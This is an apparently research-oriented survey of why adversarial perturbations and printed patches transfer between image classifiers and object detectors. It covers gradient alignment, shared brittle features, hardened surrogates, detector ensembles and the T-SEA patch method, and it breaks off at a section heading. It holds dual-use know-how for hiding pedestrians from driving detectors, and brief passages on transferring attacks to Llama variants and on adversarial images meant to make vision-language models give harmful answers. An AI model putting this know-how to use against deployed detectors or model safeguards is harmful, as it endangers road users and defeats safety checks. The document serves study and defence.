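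Demontis and colleagues varied the regularisation of otherwise similar models and found that simpler surrogates work better. Bayer and colleagues compared detectors of different sizes and found that larger ones usually produce patches that transfer better. Both findings could hold if a large, well-trained detector has a more stable loss than a small one. Measuring V for detectors would test this, but would require retraining each one several times.

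### Nearly orthogonal gradients that did not prevent transfer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured the gradients of three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all ImageNet classifiers. The average cosine between the gradients of any two models was 0.01 to 0.04. Under the linear account, 1% to 4% of a small step's effect should transfer from one model to another.

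They also measured how often changes computed on one classifier fooled the others. The table gives the size of each change as its root mean square over all pixel values, which range from 0 to 255. Any wrong label counts as a success.

| | Size of change | Fooled the surrogate | Fooled the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, small | 1.2 to 1.6 | 100% | 0% to 16% |
| Optimised, large | 22.5 to 23.8 | 100% | 61% to 95% |
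| One step along the gradient | 23.5 to 23.7 | 95% to 99% | 75% to 93% |
| Random noise | 23.6 | no surrogate | 14% to 33% |

The small changes behaved as expected from the cosines. The large ones transferred well, and noise of the same size explains only a modest part of their effect. The single gradient step also transferred well, and it is the closest test of the formula because the derivation uses the same step.

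Low cosines are compatible with high success rates because the success rate counts mistakes, not how much the loss rises. With a cosine of 0.02, a step of size 23 should affect the target as much as a white-box step of about 0.5. Liu and colleagues' white-box changes of 1.2 to 1.6 always succeeded, but they weren't looking for the smallest change that would work. A change of 0.5 might therefore have been enough for many images, though the published results don't show whether it was.

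The cosines also did not predict which pairs would transfer best. ResNet-152 had a cosine of 0.03 with ResNet-50 and 0.01 with GoogLeNet, yet its large optimised changes fooled ResNet-50 on 82% of images and GoogLeNet on 89%. With 100 images, that gap could be chance, but the threefold difference in alignment should have favoured ResNet-50. GoogLeNet was the model most easily fooled by random noise, so its sensitivity may have made up for the poorer alignment.

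Liu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation based on one photograph of a fish. They moved the image along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, and mapped where each of five classifiers still gave the right label. The five regions had similar outlines, and all were narrower along the gradient than along the random direction, so a long step along the gradient left all of them. VGG-16's region also contained a small hole, where VGG-16 alone was wrong. A small optimised change can end up in such a hole and fool only the surrogate. Moving against the gradient should have made VGG-16 more certain, but it also led to mistakes sooner than moving in the random direction, which shows the limits of the linear account.

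Transfer almost disappeared when the attacker wanted a specific wrong label. Changes of about the same size always produced the chosen label on the surrogate, but did so in at most 4% of cases on the other models. Increasing the size to about 31 did not help. Liu and colleagues also uploaded the images optimised for a specific label on VGG-16 to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. Its labels were unrelated to the image's true content in 57% of cases, but they were close to the attacker's choice in only 2%. A specific goal also transferred badly between 3D detectors, where Ju and colleagues' camouflage moved a box by at most 0.13 m on an unseen model.

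### The same network with other random weights

Training starts from random weights, so two runs with the same data and architecture end with different models. Katzir and Elovici (2021) isolated this source of variation in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*. They trained one surrogate network on handwritten digits, then 100 targets that differed from it only in their initial weights. For each of 1,000 images, they used the surrogate to make 100 adversarial versions and measured what share of the 100 targets each version fooled.

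This share depended mostly on the original image. Its standard deviation was 0.02 among versions of the same image and 0.18 across all versions. An attacker therefore gains little by trying another version of the same image. Even an attacker who knows the target's architecture and training data can't tell whether a version will fool that particular target. Katzir and Elovici argue that this makes transfer useless to attackers who can't risk failing, such as someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport, for whom even an 80% chance of success would be too low.

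Their method searches along the surrogate's decision boundary and produces adversarial versions that lie just beyond it, so a slightly different boundary in the target is enough to undo the attack. Attackers who print patches usually optimise well past the boundary and need one pattern to work on many images, so their results should depend less on the initial weights. Weights can still matter, as Wu and colleagues showed when they digitally tested their YOLOv3 patch on a retrained copy of its surrogate.

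### Overlapping features inside a network

The gradient account does not explain why two models' gradients point in similar or different directions. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trace these similarities and differences to how networks store information. A network represents a feature, such as a colour or a class of object, as a direction in its activation space. If it has more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so increasing one feature also changes the readings of others. This arrangement is called superposition, and an attacker can exploit the overlaps.

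One of their examples has two models that each store three features in two dimensions. Features 1 and 2 point along the axes in both. Feature 3 lies halfway between them in model A, but in model B it is turned by 90 degrees and points away from feature 2. To change the answer from class 1 to class 2, the best attack adjusts the three inputs in these proportions:

$$\delta_A\propto(-1,\;1,\;0),\qquad \delta_B\propto(-1,\;1,\;-\sqrt{2})$$

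The best attack on model B also suppresses feature 3, which has no effect on this decision in model A. The cosine between the two attacks is 0.71, so each loses 29% of its effect on the other model. Rotating all of a model's directions together would change nothing, because the overlaps depend only on the angles between features.

Stevinson and colleagues tested how attacks transfer between small synthetic networks that differed only in their random seeds. Each network had to pick the class with the most evidence in the input. The researchers controlled how similarly the networks arranged their features by changing which inputs tended to be active together. The table gives the similarity for networks with six classes and two dimensions.

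| Inputs in the training data | Similarity of arrangements | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classes arranged in a ring, with neighbours often active together | 0.92 | 98% |
| Classes active in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |

When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the features no longer overlapped, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

The transfer rates come from these synthetic networks. The experiments on image classifiers, mainly vision transformers trained on small photographs, tested whether overlaps predict the structure of an attack and whether they recur between training runs. The overlaps predicted it well when the researchers forced ten classes into two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly with ten dimensions (0.16). Models trained from scratch arranged their classes similarly, apparently because the same pairs of classes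 were hard to tell apart. A model pretrained on ImageNet became almost perfectly accurate, and its arrangement then varied randomly between runs. Developers often build detectors on pretrained networks, so it is unclear whether two detectors would have similar enough arrangements for this mechanism to explain transfer between them. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and other weaknesses may matter more in large models.

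### Attacks on internal representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks that directly change its internal activations. They consider two models that compute the same function of every image but store their features along different axes. A change to the image has the same effect on both. A change δ added to the activations does not, because each model reads it along its own axes. If the axes differ by a random rotation, the share of the effect that transfers is again a cosine, between −1 and 1. It averages zero, and in H dimensions its typical size is

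$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert\cos\theta\rvert\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For 512 dimensions this is about 3.5%, and half the time the change pushes the second model away from the attacker's goal.

One experiment used ten ResNet18 classifiers trained on the same images with different random seeds. Changes to the pixels transferred between the models with little or no loss of success. Changes optimised on the activations worked on the attacked model but hardly ever on the others, except sometimes at an early layer, where the models may not have diverged much. Making these changes larger improved success on the attacked model but not on the others.

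Similar tests on language models show that attacks can transfer when the models' representations are aligned. Attacks on the internal input vectors failed between independently developed models, whose representations had an average cosine similarity below 0.05, but transferred between fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, where the similarity exceeded 0.9.

A printed patch changes pixels, so it is one of the attacks that can transfer. But the proof assumes that both models give the same output for every possible image, including adversarial ones. Real detectors agree mainly on ordinary photographs and may respond quite differently to a patch, in which case the proof does not guarantee that the attack transfers.

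Many vision-language models use an adapter, a small network that converts image features into vectors for the language model. Gupta and colleagues argue that adapters differ so much that an adversarial image behaves like an attack on a model's internal representations, which would explain why two earlier studies failed to transfer images designed to make such models give harmful answers. If they are right, patches should transfer poorly between vision-language driving models. However, Fernandez and colleagues reported high transfer in simulation, although their attack had a broad goal and they used no control patch.

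### What can differ between two detectors

A detector processes a pattern in several stages, and the gradient is a product of their derivatives:

$$g=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[J_A^{\top}J_R^{\top}J_B^{\top}J_H^{\top}\nabla L\big]$$

J_A is the matrix of derivatives for applying the pattern to the photograph, J_R for resizing the photograph, J_B for the backbone that extracts features, and J_H for the part that turns features into boxes and scores. A difference in any of these stages can change the gradient's direction. Published comparisons rarely change one stage at a time, so how much each contributes mostly has to be inferred.

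Resizing can remove part of a pattern before the network receives it. Suppose a surrogate scales each photograph to a width of 640 pixels, at which the patch has stripes one pixel wide. A target that scales the same photograph to 416 pixels has 0.65 of a pixel for each stripe, so neighbouring stripes blend into grey. Printing and photographing a patch also remove fine detail. If the surrogate-specific part of a patch were mostly fine detail, printing would remove it, and printed patches should keep more of their effect on another model than digital ones do. In *APRICOT*, the printed patches optimised on Faster R-CNN kept less, but this is weak evidence against the idea because RetinaNet was hard to fool with any printed patch.

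Two detectors with different backbones can extract different features from the same pattern. Yet Kotuliak and colleagues' logos transferred well between two Faster R-CNNs with different backbones, both digitally and in print. Sharing a type of backbone may not improve transfer much. Liu and colleagues' digital attacks from one ResNet fooled another ResNet no better than attacks from VGG-16 did.

Detectors also generate their candidate boxes differently. Faster R-CNN has a separate proposal stage, many one-stage detectors start from anchors (preset box shapes at each position on a grid), and DETR uses a fixed set of learned queries. A hiding attack optimised on one detector lowers the scores of that detector's candidates, but another detector may have candidates at positions and scales that the optimisation never covered. Even slightly less reliable suppression of each candidate can make the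 attack fail much more often. If 50 candidates overlap a person and a patch suppresses each with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, it suppresses all 50 and hides the person 61% of the time. If the probability falls to 95% on another detector, it hides the person only 8% of the time. Real candidates overlap and tend to be suppressed together, so the drop should be smaller.

Wu and colleagues' digital results fit this explanation. R50-C4 and R50-FPN have the same type of backbone, but R50-FPN uses features at several resolutions, and its patch worked much better than R50-C4's against both YOLO detectors. Optimising against candidates from several resolutions may have produced a more general pattern, although the surrogates' separately trained weights may also have contributed to the difference.

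The output head, which produces the final scores, determines what the attacker can optimise. Some detectors multiply an objectness score by a class score, while others have only class scores. A patch that hides people by lowering the surrogate's objectness score may leave the evidence for "person" intact, so a target without an objectness score could still detect them. The attacker's loss matters too. Bayer and colleagues' loss takes its gradient for each image from a single box, while Wu and colleagues' loss can draw on many boxes.

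Kotuliak and colleagues' printed logos allow a rough physical comparison of these components. Logos made using the two Faster R-CNNs worked much less well on SSD MobileNet, which has a one-stage design and a different backbone from both. The detection stages might therefore matter more than the backbone, but SSD MobileNet also had trouble with real signs, which could explain the difference.

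## Why different models can share a weakness

An attack built against one model often fools others with different weights and a different architecture, so the models must share some weaknesses. The best-known explanation is that models learn the same fragile patterns from their training data. Experiments on image classifiers support this fairly well. There is less evidence from detectors, and in one experiment a shared architecture mattered far more to transfer than shared data.

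### Predictive but brittle features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the class well but can be reversed by a tiny change. People do not notice these patterns, but a classifier trained only for accuracy uses them as readily as it uses an animal's ears or tail. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs probably learn many of the same patterns, so a change that reverses these shared patterns fools both.

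In their definition, a feature is any function f that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, its usefulness without and with an attacker is

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big],\qquad \gamma=\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

where Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. A feature is useful if ρ is clearly above zero, and brittle if γ is negative.

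Suppose a faint texture has an average strength of +1 in photographs of cats and −1 in photographs of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time, and its ρ is 0.89. An attacker who can shift the strength by 2 lowers γ to −0.89, so the texture predicts the wrong class. A bolder feature with averages of +50 and −50 and a standard deviation of 25 has the same ρ, but the same shift only lowers its γ to 0.86.

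To test whether real photographs contain brittle features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each photograph slightly so that a classifier gave it a wrong label, then relabelled it to match. A person would see a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these photographs and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. In one version they chose the new labels at random. In the other, each class always received the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on visible content would fail the test.

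| Training photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, one fixed new label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The new classifier could only have learned to recognise real cats from the faint changes that made the first classifier label an image "cat". If those changes had only exploited a quirk of the first classifier, training on them would not have helped the new one recognise real cats.

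Ilyas and colleagues then linked this to transfer. They made the fixed-label photographs with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on them. Attacks from the ResNet-50 more often fooled normally trained versions of the architectures that had done better on ordinary photographs after this training. This would be expected if transfer depends on how readily an architecture learns the surrogate's brittle features. But five architectures are a small sample, and a general resemblance to ResNet-50 could have raised both figures.

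"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" does not claim that every attack relies on patterns in the data that help classify ordinary images. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes that do not transfer between models, and found that a classifier trained on them does not learn to recognise ordinary images. Some attacks therefore use information about the data, which other models may also have learned, while others exploit only flaws specific to the surrogate model.

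### Shared directions and their limits

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many independent changes to an image fool two models at once. They looked for directions at right angles to each other, each of which raises the surrogate's loss enough to cause a mistake. The squared cosines between a gradient and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If a step must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient to succeed, the number of such directions is therefore at most

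$$k=\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^{2}}\right\rfloor$$

If the attacker can take a step five times as long as the one needed along the gradient, α is 0.2 and there can be 25 directions. If the step can be only twice as long, there can be 4.

Tramèr and colleagues tested two fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits and found an average of 44 directions that fooled the surrogate, 25 of which also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the surrogate's directions fooled the target in 89% of cases. The often quoted figure of 25 does not carry over to other networks. For two convolutional networks, which are closer to most detectors, about 2 of the surrogate's 15 directions also fooled the target, although random mixtures still did so in 63% of cases. The number of directions also depends on how large a change the attacker may make, which is one reason to expect bold patterns to transfer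 better than faint ones.

In the adversarial direction, an image had to move an average distance of 1.64 before the surrogate changed its answer. The boundary at which the target changed its answer was 0.32 away from the surrogate's. The attacks moved images by 5, far enough to cross both boundaries.

Accurate models do not always share a weakness. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then gave two central pixels the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. The quadratic model can multiply the two pixels and classify the digit by the sign of the product, but the linear model cannot. After retraining on these images, both models were still easy to fool, but attacks made against one did not work on the other. So models trained on identical data can rely on different brittle features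 if their architectures can't learn the same ones.

### Four pairs of models

The two main explanations make different predictions about models that share either an architecture or training data, but not both.

| Architecture | Training data | If attacks mainly fit their surrogate | If models share brittle features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Some loss, from different random weights | Little loss |
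| Same | Different | Moderate loss | Little loss if both datasets contain the same patterns |
| Different | Same | Large loss | Little loss if both architectures learn the same patterns |
| Different | Different | Largest loss | Loss depends on both data and architecture |

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) reports a rare detector experiment that varies the training data but keeps the architecture fixed. It uses Faster R-CNN with either a ZFNet or a VGG-16 backbone, trained on photographs from different years of the Pascal VOC dataset. The attack adds faint digital noise optimised separately for each image, so the results do not cover patches. The table shows the effect of noise optimised on the ZFNet detector trained on photographs from 2007.

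| Target's backbone | Target's training photographs | mAP without noise | mAP with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet (the surrogate itself) | 2007 | 58.7 | 3.6 |
| ZFNet | 2007 and 2012 | 61.1 | 22.2 |
| ZFNet | 2012 only | 56.0 | 25.4 |
| VGG-16 | 2007 | 69.1 | 66.0 |
| VGG-16 | 2007 and 2012 | 72.1 | 69.5 |

The noise lowered mAP by 31 points when the backbone was the same and the photographs were entirely different, but by only 3 points when the photographs were the same and the backbone was different. Shuffling the rows and columns of the noise removed nearly all of its effect, so the drops come from the structure of the noise.

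This result clearly favours the first explanation, but the two ZFNet detectors probably shared more than an architecture. Developers usually build Faster R-CNN on a backbone already trained on ImageNet, so both detectors may have started from the same weights. The photographs from 2007 and 2012 also show the same kinds of objects and may well contain the same brittle patterns.

Between detectors with different architectures but the same training data, patch transfer ranges from none to full. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) tested patches optimised on YOLOv2 against three other detectors, all trained on COCO. The patches did not transfer to Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN. They succeeded against YOLOv3 in only 10% to 14% of cases, although they worked very well against it from some viewing angles. Yet Wu and colleagues' patch, optimised on a YOLOv2 model also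 trained on COCO, transferred fully to two Faster R-CNNs.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* attributes good transfer between versions of YOLO to their shared architectural features, but YOLO detectors usually share training data too, so this transfer doesn't show which of the two causes it. The paper also reports successful transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which the YOLO architecture cannot explain.

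Both explanations can account for part of a single pattern's effect. Shared data may also be one reason two models have similar gradients. A different architecture can reduce transfer under either explanation, because architecture also affects which features a model learns. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling test could separate the two effects for detectors. An experimenter would measure how well each architecture learns from another detector's altered images, then check whether this predicts transfer better than architectural similarity does.

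### Backbone, pretraining and training data

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 classifiers to tell real face images from manipulated ones. They combined six backbones, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. This design separates factors that detectors in most other studies share all at once. Their attacks add faint digital noise that makes a fake image pass as real. They did not print or photograph the altered images, and the classifiers do not locate objects, so the study is only indirect evidence about physical attacks.

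Mamede and colleagues used two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT. CW-EOT averages over small rotations, shifts, scale changes and noise, much as attackers do when they prepare a pattern for printing. To isolate the effect of each property, they compared pairs of classifiers that matched on the other relevant properties. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the attack success rate.

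| Surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| The exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| The pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| The training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Only the broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Every shared property helped attacks transfer, but which mattered most depended on the attack. For AutoAttack, it was the backbone, as in the Faster R-CNN experiment. For CW-EOT, pretraining and training data mattered more, which fits the idea that models learn common features from data. CW-EOT is more similar to the way printed patterns are optimised, so shared data might also matter more for printed patterns. This is speculative, because the two attacks also differ in other ways. For example, CW-EOT pushes the surrogate past its decision threshold by a margin.

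Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so no two models in the experiment differ only in their random weights. Some of the apparent effect of a property could therefore be chance variation between training runs, although the averages cover many pairs.

### Hardened models as surrogates and targets

Adversarial training hardens a model by computing a harmful change to every training image at each step, then updating the model to give the right label despite the change. A model that has learned to ignore faint, brittle features should depend more on features that are hard to reverse, and other hardened models are likely to depend on the same ones.

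Extending an example from the previous section shows why this can help an attacker. Suppose each model's gradient has a part shared by all models, with a squared length of 1, and a private part with a squared length of 49. A step of length 1 along one model's gradient raises that model's loss by about 7.1 and another model's by 0.14. If hardening reduces the private part's squared length to 1 and leaves the shared part unchanged, the same step raises the losses by 1.4 and 0.71. Hardening both models therefore makes a direct attack five times weaker but an attack transferred between them five times stronger. Even if hardening also halved the length of the shared part, the transferred attack would raise the loss by 0.22, which is still more than the 0.14 before hardening.

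Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested this on image classifiers, using four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a hardened version. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on attacked images, so a lower figure means better transfer.

| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Hardened targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
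| Hardened | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Hardened surrogates worked better against both kinds of target, especially hardened ones. The columns are not directly comparable because hardened models make more mistakes even on clean images, and the hardened targets classified only about 59% to 69% of those correctly. Comparisons within a column avoid this problem, and against hardened targets the choice of surrogate made a difference of 35 points.

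The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, but the classifiers were hardened only against changes of up to 2. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that at a limit of 16 an attack may succeed by damaging the image in a way that would confuse any model. They therefore reduced the limit to 4 and used only images that every model had classified correctly before the attack. Under these conditions, attacks optimised on one hardened classifier fooled hardened classifiers of other architectures in 5.8% of cases on average. That rate is low, but these classifiers also resisted most white-box attacks, and transferred attacks succeeded on average a little under a fifth as often as white-box ones. Attacks optimised on an ordinary ResNet-50 always fooled that model but fooled other ordinary classifiers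 in only 2.8% of cases.

Attacks rarely transferred between two models with the same architecture when only one was hardened. Attacks from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the hardened one in 0.4% of cases, and attacks in the other direction succeeded in 5.6%. Wang and colleagues also mapped whether raising each pixel's value would increase the loss, lower it or have little effect. The maps of hardened classifiers agreed with one another even across architectures, while those of ordinary classifiers had almost nothing in common.

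Awad and colleagues offer a similar explanation based on which parts of an image influence a classifier's answer. In their example, a hardened classifier relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. One example cannot establish the cause, but this one fits the other results.

Hardening still protects a model against direct attacks and against attacks from ordinary surrogates. But these experiments suggest that it can make a group of models easier to attack if the attacker also uses a hardened surrogate, because the weaknesses that remain are more alike. All of these attacks used faint digital noise on classifiers, so these findings would need to be tested separately for hardened detectors and printed patches.

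### Brittle patterns or visible pictures

In Ilyas and colleagues' definition, whether a feature is brittle depends on Δ, the set of changes the attacker may make. A patch can replace every pixel it covers. If Δ includes pasting in a poster, even the feature "there is a stop sign here" is brittle, because a poster of a stop sign can create it. For patches, it is more useful to distinguish patterns that mean nothing to a person from recognisable pictures of things.

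Patches may rely more on recognisable content than faint noise does, because one patch must work on many images. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) studies faint patterns that each push many images towards a chosen class. It finds that these patterns have properties closer to human perception than noise made for a single image, and carry a much weaker signal from brittle features. But it did not test patches.

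Tramèr and colleagues found a visible shared weakness that can be exploited without a surrogate model. They computed the average difference between images of a 3 and images of a 7, and added a small amount of it to each image so that the digit looked slightly more like the other one. A faint ghost digit appeared in some images, but a person could still easily read the correct digit. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from almost 100% to 76% for a convolutional network.

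Attacks that create a false object can be compared with ordinary pictures of that object. In the road-poster experiment, photographs of vehicles worked almost as well as optimised posters on one of the 3D detectors. Hiding attacks are harder to interpret because there is no obvious picture that should make a person disappear. Wu and colleagues' best patch worked poorly upside down, but turning it over would disrupt both a recognisable picture and a meaningless texture, so the result doesn't show which of the two the detector was responding to.

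Several tests could separate the two possibilities for hiding patches:

- **Blurring:** An experimenter could remove the fine texture from a patch and measure the loss on the surrogate and on other detectors. If the loss were much smaller on the other detectors, coarse shapes would be responsible for most of the transfer.
- **Redrawing:** People could describe what they see in a patch, and an artist or image generator could draw it without access to any detector. If the drawing worked as well on unseen detectors as the patch, visible content would be enough to explain the transfer.
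- **Relabelling:** Ilyas and colleagues' experiment would also work with patches, but it would need many different ones for each class, since a detector could simply memorise a single patch. Repeating it with blurred patches would show whether the predictive information was in the fine texture.

Bayer and colleagues found that larger detectors usually make better surrogates. This may be because a larger detector learns more of the brittle patterns that other detectors use, or because it represents people's appearance more accurately.

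### Secrecy and model diversity

Keeping a model's architecture and training data secret makes it harder to attack, but weaknesses it shares with other models limit the protection. Mamede and colleagues found that attacks made with a single surrogate succeeded on average in 7% of cases with AutoAttack and 20% with CW-EOT. They then considered an attacker who has many surrogates, none with the target's backbone or complete training set, and who can pick the attack that works best on each image. For this attacker, at least one attack succeeded on 64% of images.

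That figure is an upper bound, because choosing the right attack requires feedback from the target. The attack could also differ for each image, while a printed patch has to work throughout an encounter. Surrogates could have the same pretraining as the target, which was among the most helpful shared properties. A developer who hides the final model but builds it on a well-known public backbone may therefore give attackers a useful surrogate.

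Running different models together protects a system only if the same pattern rarely fools all of them. Suppose a car brakes when either of two detectors reports a pedestrian, and a transferred patch hides the pedestrian from each detector 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, the patch hides the pedestrian from both detectors 4% of the time. If the detectors always fail together, that figure is 20%, and the second detector adds no protection against the patch.

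Switching between models at random has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues tested defences that clean an image before passing it to a classifier, with methods ranging from simple blurring to image generators. An attack optimised through one of these defences got past eight others in 58% to 96% of cases. Different defences can therefore share a weakness when they protect the same model. Because the classifier was always the same, the result does not show how well switching between entirely different systems would work.

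Diversity also offers less protection against an attacker who has a copy of every model. In the Faster R-CNN experiment, noise from the ZFNet detector hardly affected the VGG-16 detector, and vice versa. But when the experimenters added the two noise patterns together, mAP fell to 4 on one detector and 7 on the other, nearly as low as with each detector's own noise. Combining two patches might be harder, since both would have to fit into the same printed area.

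An attack's success also depends on how the system combines its detectors. For example, an attack might fool each of two detectors 20% of the time, independently of the other. If the car brakes when either one reports a pedestrian, an attack that creates a false pedestrian has to fool only one of them and succeeds 36% of the time, compared with 20% against a single detector. Requiring both to agree cuts that to 4%, but a patch that hides a real pedestrian then succeeds 36% of the time.

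## Improving transfer with a single surrogate

Models share some weaknesses, but an attacker with one surrogate cannot directly tell these from weaknesses that only the surrogate has. Choosing a larger or adversarially trained surrogate can help. Researchers have also changed the optimisation. Some treat the pattern like a model that can overfit, and vary the images, the surrogate and the pattern during optimisation. Others attack the surrogate's internal features or attention instead of its final scores, assuming that models differ less there. Both approaches have lowered the scores of unseen detectors considerably in digital tests, but some of the gain comes from ordinary tuning, and few groups have measured the gain with printed patterns.

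### Keeping a patch from overfitting

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, compare optimising a patch with training a model. The patch takes the place of the model's weights, and the surrogate becomes part of the training data, so the patch can overfit to the surrogate as well as to the images. Statistical learning theory limits how much worse a trained model does on new data:

$$R_{\text{new}}\le R_{\text{train}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log c+\log(1/\sigma)}{N}}$$

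R_train is the error on N training examples, R_new is the expected error on new ones, and c measures how complex the model can be. The bound holds with probability 1 − σ. The gap between R_train and R_new shrinks with more examples or a less complex model. For a patch, each example is an image paired with a detector, so the attacker wants many images, many detectors, and a patch that does not depend on intricate details.

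T-SEA imitates this with a single detector. Huang and colleagues slightly crop, flip, rotate and recolour the training photographs, so that the patch does not come to depend on particular images. They also alter the surrogate's layers at random. Many networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction F(z) to their input z. T-SEA replaces the normal output with

$$z+\kappa F(z)$$

where κ is 1 half of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 2. The patch has to work on all these versions of the surrogate, so it should rely less on any one exact computation. Finally, in 90% of cases they mask part of the patch with a grey square whose sides are 40% as long as the patch's. An effect that came from one small area would disappear whenever the square covered it, so the optimisation has to spread the effect over the whole patch.

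The bound assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the same population as the new ones. Randomly altered copies of YOLOv2 may all share its peculiarities. The theory therefore gives a reason to try these methods but does not guarantee that they improve transfer.

### Where T-SEA's gain comes from

Huang and colleagues compared T-SEA with AdvPatch, the older attack it builds on, using each of eight detectors in turn as the surrogate. They pasted the patches onto people in INRIA photographs and measured mAP using each detector's own output on clean images as the ground truth, so every detector scores 100 without a patch. Lower values in the table mean a stronger attack.

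| Surrogate | Surrogate, AdvPatch | Surrogate, T-SEA | Other seven, AdvPatch | Other seven, T-SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 36.5 | 9.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 13.9 | 5.8 | 57.2 | 40.3 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 1.4 | 0.5 | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| YOLOv4 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 36.2 | 14.2 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 14.5 | 4.1 | 55.9 | 42.4 |
| YOLOv5 | 13.4 | 1.4 | 48.3 | 19.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 8.6 | 3.1 | 26.8 | 10.9 |
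| SSD | 15.1 | 5.1 | 51.6 | 19.3 |

T-SEA lowered the unseen detectors' average score by 14 to 32 points and the surrogate's own score by 1 to 15. The drop was larger on the unseen detectors for all eight surrogates. But AdvPatch had already brought every surrogate's score below 20, which left little room for improvement there, so a generally stronger attack would have produced similar results.

Another of their tests avoids this problem. They applied the patches optimised on YOLOv5 to 559 images from security cameras. YOLOv5 had an mAP of 38 with AdvPatch and 39 with T-SEA, while the unseen detectors averaged 34 with AdvPatch and 20 with T-SEA. The two patches were almost equally strong on the surrogate, and neither brought its mAP close to zero, so this is good evidence that T-SEA improves transfer itself.

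The three methods against overfitting may not account for most of the improvement, however, because T-SEA also differs from AdvPatch in two ordinary settings. Huang and colleagues made the learning rate fall more steadily and used a smaller patch during optimisation, which favours large shapes over fine detail. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, they tested the retuned attack separately and included a grey control patch. The last column of the table gives the average effect on the other detectors as a share of the effect on YOLOv2, after subtracting the effect of the grey patch.

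| Patch | YOLOv2 | Other seven | Share transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 67.8 | 75.0 | |
| AdvPatch | 5.7 | 36.5 | 62% |
| AdvPatch, retuned | 3.6 | 16.6 | 91% |
| T-SEA | 1.7 | 9.2 | 100% |

Retuning produced 20 of the 27 points that T-SEA gained on the unseen detectors. Varied images, random layers and masking together added the other 7.

Huang and colleagues also tested each of the three techniques separately, with YOLOv5 as the surrogate. Masking helped most, lowering the unseen detectors' average score by 16 points and the surrogate's score by 7. Random changes to the layers lowered the unseen average by 9 points and the surrogate's score by 1. Varied images lowered the unseen average by 6 points but raised the surrogate's score by 5, as would be expected if the patch had become less specific to YOLOv5 and more general in its effect. Huang and colleagues describe the starting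 point of this experiment as the retuned attack, but its scores exactly match those of AdvPatch in their other tables. If it was AdvPatch, the complete method's gain of 29 points again includes the retuning.

The optimiser used to update the patch can also affect transfer. YOLOv5 scored almost the same against AdvPatch with Adam (13.4) as with projected gradient descent (13.6), but the unseen detectors scored 48.3 with Adam and 38.7 with projected gradient descent. Researchers comparing two attacks can therefore mistake the effect of different optimisers for an advantage of the newer method.

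### Why attacks on final scores may overfit

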